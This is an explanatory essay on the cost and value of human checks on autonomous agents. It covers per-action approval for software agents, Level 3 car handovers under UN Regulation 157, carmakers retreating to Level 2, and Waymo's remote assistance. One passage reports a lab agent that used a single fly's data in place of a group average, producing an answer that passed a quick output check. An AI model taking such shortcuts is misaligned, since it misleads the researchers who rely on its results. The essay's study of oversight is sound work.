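# When Safety Checks Turn Autonomous Agents Back into Advisory Tools

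## What separates an autonomous agent from an advisory tool

An autonomous agent is a system that acts on the world without a person deciding each action. Examples include a robotaxi that changes lanes, a program that sends its own orders to a stock exchange, and a coding assistant that edits files and runs them. An advisory tool, such as a route planner or a warning light, produces output that has no effect until a person acts on it. People deploy agents largely to save their own time or attention. Because agents make mistakes, people also place checks on them, and those checks take time and attention too.

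Passi and Singh describe the resulting dilemma in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society. If users have to review every action, agents "lose much of their practical value". If users have too little visibility or control, oversight becomes nominal, and they may have a pause button or an approval prompt but not the means to supervise. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, warns that excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating, and that review itself gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following the agent too closely turns a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

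### Who decides and who does the work

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys uses of the word "agent" and shows that it has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Under either definition, it is unclear whether a system that can do all of this but has to stop and wait for permission is still an agent.

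A system is advisory in effect if it can act but does so only when a person approves each consequential step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and that a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Changing a setting can therefore turn an autonomous agent into one that is advisory in effect, even if its model and tools stay the same.

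An agent that needs approval for each action still differs from an adviser. An adviser tells a programmer which twelve files to change, whereas the agent changes them itself once the programmer clicks "allow". In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated selecting a decision from implementing it, so that a designer can automate each to a different degree. Per-action approval automates implementation, which saves the person work, but leaves the final decision with them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a simulation study with thirty subjects, found that performance in normal conditions improved most when the machine took over implementation. When the automation failed, however, people who had been removed from implementation recovered less well.

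An agent that needs approval for consequential actions saves labour that an adviser would not, but the user still makes the important decisions. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature on something consequential, is the fourth of five levels, near the autonomous end. Judged by who makes the important decisions, the same agent is advisory in effect. Both descriptions are right, because the first is based on how much the user has to do and the second on whether anything important can happen without the user. The two descriptions diverge further when approval is a formality. Feng and colleagues observe that if an agent needs only a simple approval to achieve something risky, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

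### Three kinds of check

A useful way to sort checks is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Per-action approval makes the system wait for a person to allow each action. If the person is away, the agent does nothing until they return. This is a safe default, but it makes saying yes the only quick way to get any benefit from the agent.

Standing attention requires a person to watch the system throughout, whether or not they intervene. If the person does nothing, the system carries on, even when it is about to make a mistake.

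An automatic limit is a rule that software enforces by blocking or stopping an action without waiting for anyone, so no person has to be present. Typical limits are a cap on the size of an order or a folder the agent cannot write to. But somebody has to foresee the harm and write the rule beforehand, and the software will not stop a damaging action that breaks no rule.

A kill switch, which halts a system entirely, can work in either of the last two ways. It is an automatic limit if software triggers it at a set threshold, but a switch operated by a person is only as effective as that person's attention, so it requires standing attention. Feng and colleagues describe a fully autonomous fifth level at which the user's only control is an emergency off-switch, and they add that users will need effective monitoring tools to detect when to use it.

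Road vehicles have the most developed vocabulary for these differences. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. It leaves out systems that only warn the driver, because they do none of the driving. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, and the driver keeps that role even when not paying attention. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions without supervision, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the car needs no such person within the area or conditions it was designed for.

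The silence test separates these levels well. According to *Level of Driving Automation*, a table of roles from the law firm Simmons Wavelength, a Level 2 driver must take over the entire task immediately when the situation requires it. If the driver does nothing, nobody corrects the car's errors, although some models brake to a stop when the driver gives no sign of supervising. Under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technically equivalent text that SAE issued with the standards body ISO, a Level 3 car keeps driving for at least several seconds after its request for the driver to take over. If nobody responds for long enough, a separate function of the vehicle can bring it to a controlled stop, possibly in its lane. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a stable stopped condition by itself, for example by turning on its hazard lights and parking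 on the shoulder. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that the levels remain the most widely used scheme despite complaints about their clarity, and that a clearly better one is hard to find.

For software agents, the mix of checks is less settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and oversight assisted by other AI systems, all matched to the action's risk and reversibility. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Under this approach, removing checks is planned from the start, so it is important to know what burden each check imposes and what it catches.

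### What a check costs

Suppose a task would take a person H minutes. An agent does it instead, asking for n approvals that take a minutes each, and at the end the person spends r minutes reviewing the result. Then:

Time saved = H − (n × a + r)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 60 minutes, a is 30 seconds and r is 15 minutes. With no approvals, the person saves 45 minutes. Forty approvals take 20 minutes and reduce the saving to 25. Ninety approvals take 45 minutes and eliminate the saving, and with any more the person would have finished sooner by doing the job alone. The break-even number is (H − r) / a, so answering each prompt in half the time doubles it, which is one incentive to click faster.

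The number of prompts, n, depends on how often the work triggers a rule the developer has written, such as "ask before deleting anything". *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) models this by assigning a higher cost to decisions the agent escalates to a person than to decisions it makes alone. The expected cost of a case therefore rises with the expected number of visits to situations that trigger escalation. Longer tasks do not help if the prompts and the final review grow along with them, because what matters is the amount of checking required per hour of work replaced.

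The final review can take just as much effort. Passi and Singh describe a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages. A user auditing the steps would have had to read 7,230 words of log, which takes about half an hour at 240 words a minute. A patient person with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably answer the question in less time.

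However, the formula wrongly treats n and r as independent. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmations at selected points during a multi-step task with a single confirmation at the end. The intermediate checks reduced total time, especially when the agent went wrong early. Participants who saw errors only at the end had to go back over every step without knowing where to look. 77% of participants disagreed that the intermediate checkpoints disrupted their work. The first few approvals can therefore save more time than they take by shortening the review and the repairs. The study gives little reason to expect the same of the fortieth, since participants liked that the design spared them from confirming every small step.

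A high number of questions does not always mean a high cost, either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human. The best-performing agents sometimes ask more while the total cost falls, because they keep working after asking and withdraw any question they resolve themselves. Only the questions a person answers belong in n. The paper also recommends coordinating the agents' questions centrally and charging each question for the attention it uses, which amounts to treating a as a price.

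The calculation is different for standing attention. The person has to watch for as long as the task runs, so the time saved is H minus the running time. A car trip takes about as long whoever is driving, so the saving is roughly zero. The number of interventions doesn't change this, because a driver who has to grab the wheel only once a year still has to watch the road for every minute of every trip. The automation may make the trip less tiring, but it frees no time for anything else. Making a supervised car ten times more reliable therefore saves its driver no time until somebody lifts the requirement to watch, when the driver gets the whole saving at once.

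A software agent that does an hour's work in five minutes saves a user who watches all five minutes 55 minutes, but only if the user can follow the work at that speed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such monitoring is difficult. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated a job because they thought the operator unreliable, then left the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it failed. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The computer also got the job because it decides faster and on more information than the operator, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote.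 If a person must follow the details, she argued, the computer has to work by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. Slowing a five-minute agent to reading speed loses much of the time it saved. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do, and that engineers should not build the process if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

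She also cited a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer assistance than without it. The operators still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to their workload, so the saving in the formula was negative.

A plant operator's job was to monitor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone using an AI agent has to judge whether each step is safe while also pursuing a goal of their own. The time they spend on checks reduces the time the agent was meant to save them.

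### When a check pays

A check can be worth having even when it saves nobody any time. It pays when:

(chance of harm) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss) > cost of the check

Suppose a person's time is worth $60 an hour, so a 30-second approval costs 50 cents. If one action in a thousand would do harm and the person catches half of the harmful ones, the approval is worth its cost when the average loss from a harmful action exceeds $1,000. Deleting a company's customer database easily passes that threshold, while renaming a variable in a test file does not come near it. An agent that asks for approval of both uses 50 cents of the person's time on each, though only the check on the deletion is worth it. The inequality also explains why a supervised car can make sense even though the driver saves no time, since the possible loss is a life.

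*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a rule for how many actions to review. Let s be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors can spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either, so the harm grows with s at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then:

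(1 − s) × c + s × h × (1 + β × s)

If errors do not spread (β = 0), the best policy is to review every action when the harm per action, h, exceeds the review cost, c, and otherwise to review none. If errors spread and h is below c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed can lie in between, at s = (c − h) / (2βh). In the example given there, with h at a third of c, that share is 0.78, so a person should review roughly one action in five. The exact figure depends on the parameters, but the result shows that reviewing nothing can be a mistake even when each action would do too little harm by itself to justify a review.

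The model overstates the value of review because it treats the reviewer's time as the only loss from a reviewed action, as if reviewers caught all the harm. If they catch only a fraction d of it, and errors do not spread, review is worthwhile only when d × h exceeds c. The fraction d also falls as prompts accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who answer one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each additional prompt then takes about as much time as the last but catches less harm.

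What a check catches also depends on what the reviewer examines. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed a quick check of the output. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer.

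The people who carry out a check are often not the people it protects. Each approval takes the user's time, but a bad action may harm a customer or a pedestrian, so a user who considers only their own time will drop checks that were worth keeping. But a company that benefits from having someone to blame has a reason to keep an approval step that catches almost nothing. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

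## Eyes-off cars that hand control back to the driver

In a handover, a Level 3 car signals its driver to take over and then returns control. In theory, a driver is better off being on call for handovers than supervising a Level 2 car for the whole trip. Mercedes-Benz and BMW put Level 3 cars on sale, and Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, developed its own system. By 2026 all three had pulled back from Level 3, and Mercedes was promoting a system that drives in many more places but requires the driver to watch the road.

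### How a handover works

The main international rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It sets the conditions for approving an "automated lane keeping system", which steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without input from the driver.

The system is off each time the driver starts the car, and only the driver can deliberately turn it on. It may start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car's self-checks must find no fault, its data recorder must be working, and the weather and road must be suitable. The road must also ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means a motorway. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the car generally has to start handing control back to the driver at once.

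While the system drives, the car monitors the driver. It must begin a handover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. The car must give a warning unless it has detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, and it must begin a handover if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for up to 45 seconds before the car tells them to take over.

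Under the regulation, this request is a "transition demand", and its timing depends on the cause. For an event known in advance, such as the exit the driver plans to take, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching the place if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a truck, it has to come as soon as the car detects the problem. The driver gets a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and any film on the car's own screens stops. Within four seconds the demand has to become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or a similar physical warning. The car keeps driving in the meantime, though it may slow down.

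A driver can complete the handover by taking hold of the wheel, and the system switches off once the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The car is allowed to fade out its steering support gradually. It is not allowed to switch automatically to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so the driver goes from doing none of the driving to nearly all of it.

If the driver does nothing, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is gentler than an emergency stop. It stops in its own lane unless it can move somewhere safer, such as the hard shoulder. The driver cannot use the system again until they restart the car. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately.

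If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself rather than give the driver ten seconds to take over. This makes the handover a different check from supervision, in which the driver is there to catch the car's mistakes, including those the car does not detect. A Level 3 driver deals only with situations that the car recognises as beyond its abilities, so if the car fails to recognise a hazard, it does not ask the driver to take over.

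### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Regulation 157 took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and originally capped the system's speed at 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h. At a 2020 session, the Swiss expert called an increase to 130 km/h counterproductive, and the experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs.

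If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop at the normal limit for braking. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres and needs another 163, a total of more than half a kilometre. The amendment ties a car's maximum speed to the forward range of its sensors. It also allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum-risk manoeuvre, presumably because stopping in a fast lane is itself a hazard.

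Ten seconds is plenty of time to take hold of a wheel, but it may not be enough to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. The regulation does not test for that. It counts drivers as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead, whether or not they understand what they see. The poorer recovery from failures in the simulation study described earlier gives some reason for concern, especially since a Level 3 driver has stopped monitoring the driving as well as doing it.

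### What Drive Pilot allowed

Mercedes's Drive Pilot was the first system to meet Regulation 157. Germany had amended its road traffic law in 2017 to allow Level 3 driving. Its motor transport authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot in December 2021, according to EVTrader's *First internationally valid system approval for conditionally automated driving* (2021). German sales began in May 2022.

At first the system worked only in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h. In December 2024 the KBA approved a version for flowing traffic at up to 95 km/h. TÜV Rheinland carried out the approval tests, and its *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) lists some of the remaining conditions. The car had to be in the right-hand lane with another vehicle ahead of it, and the temperature had to be above 4 °C. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the system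 cost at least €5,950 and could operate under such conditions on all 13,191 kilometres of the German motorway network. The driver could legally watch television, read a newspaper or work.

The American version did less. Mercedes-Benz announced in *Certification for SAE Level 3 system for U.S. market* (2023) that Nevada had confirmed the system's compliance with state rules. The system was limited to dense freeway traffic at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The Drive explains that Nevada does not test such systems itself and relies on the carmaker to certify that the car can stop safely after a malfunction. California required a permit. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023), it covered designated highways in daylight at up to 40 mph, but not construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog. Owners had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it, and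 the company had to show insurance or a bond of $5 million.

Jones (2024) reported in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* that American customers paid $2,500 a year. State records she obtained showed 65 of the cars for sale in California on 11 April 2024. The first sale there came within about a week of that date, four months after Mercedes said it had put the cars on the market. Mercedes would not confirm its sales figures, and a few months of sales in one state are weak evidence of demand.

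The price looks worse per hour of freed time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commuter drives 230 days a year and Drive Pilot handles 30 minutes of each day's driving. The $2,500 subscription then buys 115 hours, at about $22 an hour. If traffic usually moves faster than 40 mph, or the commuter drives home after dark, the system might handle only five minutes a day. The subscription then buys 19 hours, at about $130 an hour. The driver also may not get much done in five minutes before having to take over again.

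### Three carmakers pull back

In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described the move as a pause. Mercedes instead offered MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system it markets as "Level 2++". It can follow a route through city streets, including junctions and traffic lights, but the driver has to supervise throughout.

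The hardware changed too. Mercedes-Benz (2026), in its press kit for the car, lists ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors. There is no lidar on the list, although a year earlier the company had called this laser-based sensor essential for Level 3. (WardsAuto, which spoke to Mercedes representatives over several months, does describe a lidar as part of the new system.)

An April 2026 analysis by S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, from this year's revision of the 7 Series, and that Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025. Audi gave up Level 3 years earlier and has now joined the others in selling a hands-free Level 2 system, according to Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026).

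### Did safety requirements cause the retreat?

None of the three companies has publicly blamed the handover. Mercedes told WardsAuto it had reassessed American regulation and the system's value to customers. In a remark Dnistran quotes from The Verge, Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for the customer when a better one was two or three years away. techyes' *Mercedes drive pilot level 3 scrapped*, which reproduces The Verge's report, adds that Mercedes cited middling demand and high production costs. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global attributes Stellantis's decision to high costs, limited consumer interest and the complexity of proving that the system is safe.

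Of these reasons, only validation is plainly a safety requirement. BMW cited safety in 2021 when it postponed a Level 3 system planned for its iX electric car (Fortune, 2021), but that sounds more like doubt that the system was ready than a complaint that regulators were asking too much. Companies also choose which reasons to give in public, so their statements alone are not conclusive.

Fragmented regulation explains the slow growth well but the retreat poorly. In the United States, a carmaker has to deal with each state separately. Elsewhere, each country has to adopt Regulation 157 into its own law before drivers can use a Level 3 system, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have. But Germany had a suitable law and a national motorway network, and it was Mercedes's home market. If fragmented regulation had been the main problem, Mercedes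 could have kept selling the system there.

In Germany, the legal speed cap did not hold Drive Pilot back for most of the product's life. The United Nations raised its cap to 130 km/h in January 2023, yet Drive Pilot stayed at 60 km/h for two more years and then went only to 95. In late 2024 Mercedes acknowledged that German law already allowed 130 km/h and said it aimed to reach that speed by the end of the decade. The conditions attached to higher speeds may have held the system back, since a car needs longer-range sensing and the ability to change lanes while stopping to meet them. The American limits also depended partly on Mercedes. California asks the manufacturer to identify the conditions its system can handle, so the permit probably reflected what Mercedes thought the car could do.

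Safety requirements had a clearer effect on cost. A Level 3 car has to keep driving after it signals the driver to take over, and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond, even if a component has just failed. Mercedes therefore duplicated the steering, braking and electrical systems and added sensors, including a camera in the rear window, microphones to detect emergency vehicles and a detector for wet roads. According to WardsAuto, the main change needed to turn the new Level 2 system into a Level 3 one is full redundancy in steering, braking and power.

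Even under a more relaxed regulator, any carmaker that took seriously its promise to let the driver look away would have to pay for this hardware. Without it, a driver reading a newspaper could be sitting in a car with no working brakes. Some of Mercedes's cost problems had nothing to do with regulation. It ended its contract with the lidar maker Luminar, which had not met the terms and later went bankrupt. Jacobs argues in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that losing this supplier effectively stopped the system's expansion.

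Liability is separate from the handover duty, although the two are easy to confuse because both begin at Level 3. The handover duty determines what the driver must do when the car issues a demand, while liability determines who pays if the car crashes. A legislature could shift the cost of crashes from the manufacturer to the driver without changing any of the timings in Regulation 157. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, and treats this as a main reason carmakers prefer Level 2. Mercedes, BMW and Stellantis did not mention liability among the reasons they gave. It may still have been important to them, since few carmakers would want to announce that they were reluctant to take responsibility for their own system's driving.

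The companies most consistently cited weak demand, which was partly a result of the other reasons. Drivers paid thousands of dollars or euros for a system that was usually unavailable. S&P Global concluded that the first Level 3 systems "work technically but are commercially unsustainable". Safety requirements contributed to this commercial weakness by making the cars expensive and limiting where they could drive themselves. There is little sign that customers or carmakers objected to the handover itself.

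### Why the supervised system can go almost anywhere

Level 2 systems come under a different rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Its central principle is that the system assists the driver and never replaces them, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who disengages and eventually stop if they don't respond.

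Regulation 157 requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures, but Regulation 171 accepts that a Level 2 system will not recognise some conditions and may not always comply with every country's traffic rules. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for these gaps. A carmaker can therefore sell a Level 2 system that handles a city centre well most of the time, because the driver is there to step in when it doesn't. It could not sell an equally good Level 3 system for the same streets, because nobody would be watching when the system made a mistake.

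This is why the less autonomous product has the wider market. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reported that the KBA approved MB.Drive Assist Pro under Regulation 171 in November 2026. Mercedes plans to launch it in Germany in the first half of 2027, and the approval could open other markets that apply the same regulation. American customers will get the system in spring 2027, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. They will also be able to get a separate system for hands-free driving on approved highways at up to 85 mph, more than twice Drive Pilot's limit. Owners of existing cars with the right hardware will be able to buy the upgrade as a download.

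With the move from Level 3 to Level 2, though, drivers lose the time that the automation was supposed to free. Mercedes's technology chief, Markus Schäfer, had introduced Drive Pilot in America as a way of "giving back time to our customers". The new arrangement is cheaper for the manufacturer because the driver's attention replaces the duplicate hardware and the driver remains responsible. In this case, commercial pressure brought back the most demanding kind of human check, which requires the customer's constant attention.

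Drivers may not supply the attention that the arrangement depends on. Regulation 171 warns that the better a system is, the more likely its driver is to trust it and supervise less, or even mistake it for full automation. It therefore requires monitoring, but acknowledges that monitoring detects only physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly determine whether the driver is paying attention.

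### Faster Level 3 systems in development

The retreat may be temporary. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is focusing its engineering effort on a Level 3 system that works at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the speed Regulation 157 now permits. Such a system would be useful on an open motorway as well as in a jam, which would address the complaint about customer value.

Other manufacturers are entering as the first ones leave. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to its best-selling full-size SUVs and light pickups. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reports that Volkswagen's Chinese business received a Level 3 test permit in Hefei in October 2026 and is aiming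 for deliveries in 2027. A plan and a test permit are much weaker evidence than cars on sale, particularly since BMW and Stellantis also had plans. Still, they suggest that GM and Volkswagen think the first generation's problems can be fixed.

The law is also becoming less fragmented. In June 2026 the United Nations vehicle forum adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes them as the start of an evolving framework. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) says that manufacturers will have to run safety management systems covering a vehicle's whole life and keep monitoring vehicles after they go on sale. But S&P Global forecast in April that advanced Level 2 systems would grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030, and that the prospects for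 Level 3 would improve later as sensors get cheaper and software gets better.

Mercedes is also developing a robotaxi, based on the S-Class, that would drive at Level 4, with no driver and so no handover. It has begun testing a prototype on public roads in Abu Dhabi.

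## Waymo and Tesla: removing the person who watches the road

A robotaxi cannot rely on its passenger to watch the road. The passenger may be blind or asleep, and in Nashville Waymo lets teenagers as young as 13 ride alone. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, and Tesla both now run taxis with no human supervisor in the car. Waymo decided more than ten years ago that customers would not supervise reliably, and set out to build a car that did not need supervision. Tesla sells the public a system that drivers must supervise, and has been trying to improve the technology until they no longer have to.

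### Why Google gave up on handovers

In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers switched the system on after merging onto the freeway and settling into a lane. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew that cameras were recording them. They found the commute much less tiring, and one woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But another volunteer, while the car was travelling at 65 mph, turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

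John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later told journalists about footage from 2013 that showed employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). The company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the nap. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," Krafcik said. Two former engineers said the cameras had caught employees kissing and climbing out of an open window while the car was moving (*Robot cars can't count on people*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2017). A company spokesman disputed their account.

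Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. Its 2015 account cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. Under the Level 3 rules described earlier, a car can begin to stop ten seconds after its takeover request, so it could already be braking when the slowest of those drivers responded.

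The trial is weak evidence. Google's account doesn't give the number of volunteers or lapses, and the company has had a commercial reason to retell the story since it committed to fully self-driving cars. But the conditions should have favoured attention. The drivers were employees on camera, and Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that they risked losing the car if they broke the rules. Paying customers would have had less reason to follow the rules. Krafcik concluded that the better a driver-assistance system gets, the more likely people are to trust it too much. If he was right, Google could not have fixed the problem with small software improvements.

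Google also wanted to help people who cannot drive, and a car that needs a licensed driver on call is useless to them. So relying on the customer to watch the road was an unreliable check, and it also conflicted with part of the product's purpose. The trial had shown only that commuters wouldn't watch the cars, and somebody still needed to.

For years afterwards, Waymo paid its own staff to watch instead, and it still does when it enters a new city or adopts a new vehicle. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon remove the specialist from behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with employees as the first riders. It was also starting to drive a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist present. Constant attention is easier to sustain when watching is the specialist's job and the company plans for that job to end.

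### How a person advises the car

A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely by itself, but a taxi that stops whenever it cannot resolve a situation will block traffic and strand its passenger. Waymo therefore employs remote assistants. It explained their work in *Fleet response* (2024) and in more detail to the US Senate in 2026.

Suppose a car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. It sends a question to the remote assistance centre, where software passes it to an available agent with the right certification. The car keeps working on the problem while it drives or waits, and usually resolves it before the agent replies. If not, the agent looks at live video and a 3D view of what the car has detected, rewinding if necessary, and replies within seconds. The reply may be a yes or no, a lane to use or, in the hardest cases, a suggested path.

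The car then compares the reply with what its sensors show and can use, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. After the exchange, the agent goes back into a pool and may next hear from a car in another city.

The car makes the decisions, with the human as an adviser. If the adviser doesn't respond, the car continues by itself or pulls over. The truck company Aurora has adopted the same principle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the Senate that a remote specialist's failure to respond, for any reason, should not affect a truck's safety. According to its own reply, the robotaxi company May Mobility gives its agents a little more authority by letting them approve choices that would take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour. This is close to per-action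 approval for unusual cases.

Waymo has one tool that goes beyond advice. A specially trained remote worker can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a lane on a high-speed road. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Like a Level 3 driver, a remote assistant cannot catch a hazard if the car does not request help with it, and is far too slow to prevent a collision. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near her school. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), records that the car was going 17 mph and braked, and that the girl had minor injuries. A remote agent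 became involved only after the impact, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week.

Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, which would be impossible if each car needed someone to watch it constantly. It comes to about 1 minute 45 seconds of paid time per ride, including the time assistants spend waiting for a question. With a safety driver in every car, Waymo would have to pay a driver for the whole ride. The figure leaves out people in other jobs, such as roadside crews who fetch stuck vehicles, but it shows how much human attention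 Waymo has saved.

Waymo told the Senate that its cars' requests for help per mile had fallen substantially and that the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers, but it withheld the rate as confidential business information. Its staffing figure is becoming outdated. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts Waymo's September rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week.

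An average also doesn't show when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but many checked with a person first, causing what the company called a "concentrated spike" in requests. The Spokesman-Review reported that residents posted pictures of Waymo cars blocking intersections. Seventy assistants may be plenty when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut causes hundreds to need it at the same time.

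### The school bus and the Senate

American drivers must stop for a school bus loading children with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after seeing a media report of a Waymo car passing such a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the document that opened the investigation, estimated that 2,000 cars had the same software. By December Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update the software.

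A month later it happened again, this time with a remote agent involved. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out, then sent the remote centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also preliminary, notes that five other vehicles passed the bus and that there was no crash.

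The car had behaved correctly until it consulted a human. Waymo describes remote assistance as advice that the car may reject, and formally that is true here too. But the car had already stopped, and a one-word answer let it proceed, so in practice the human wrongly approved an action. The problem continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March.

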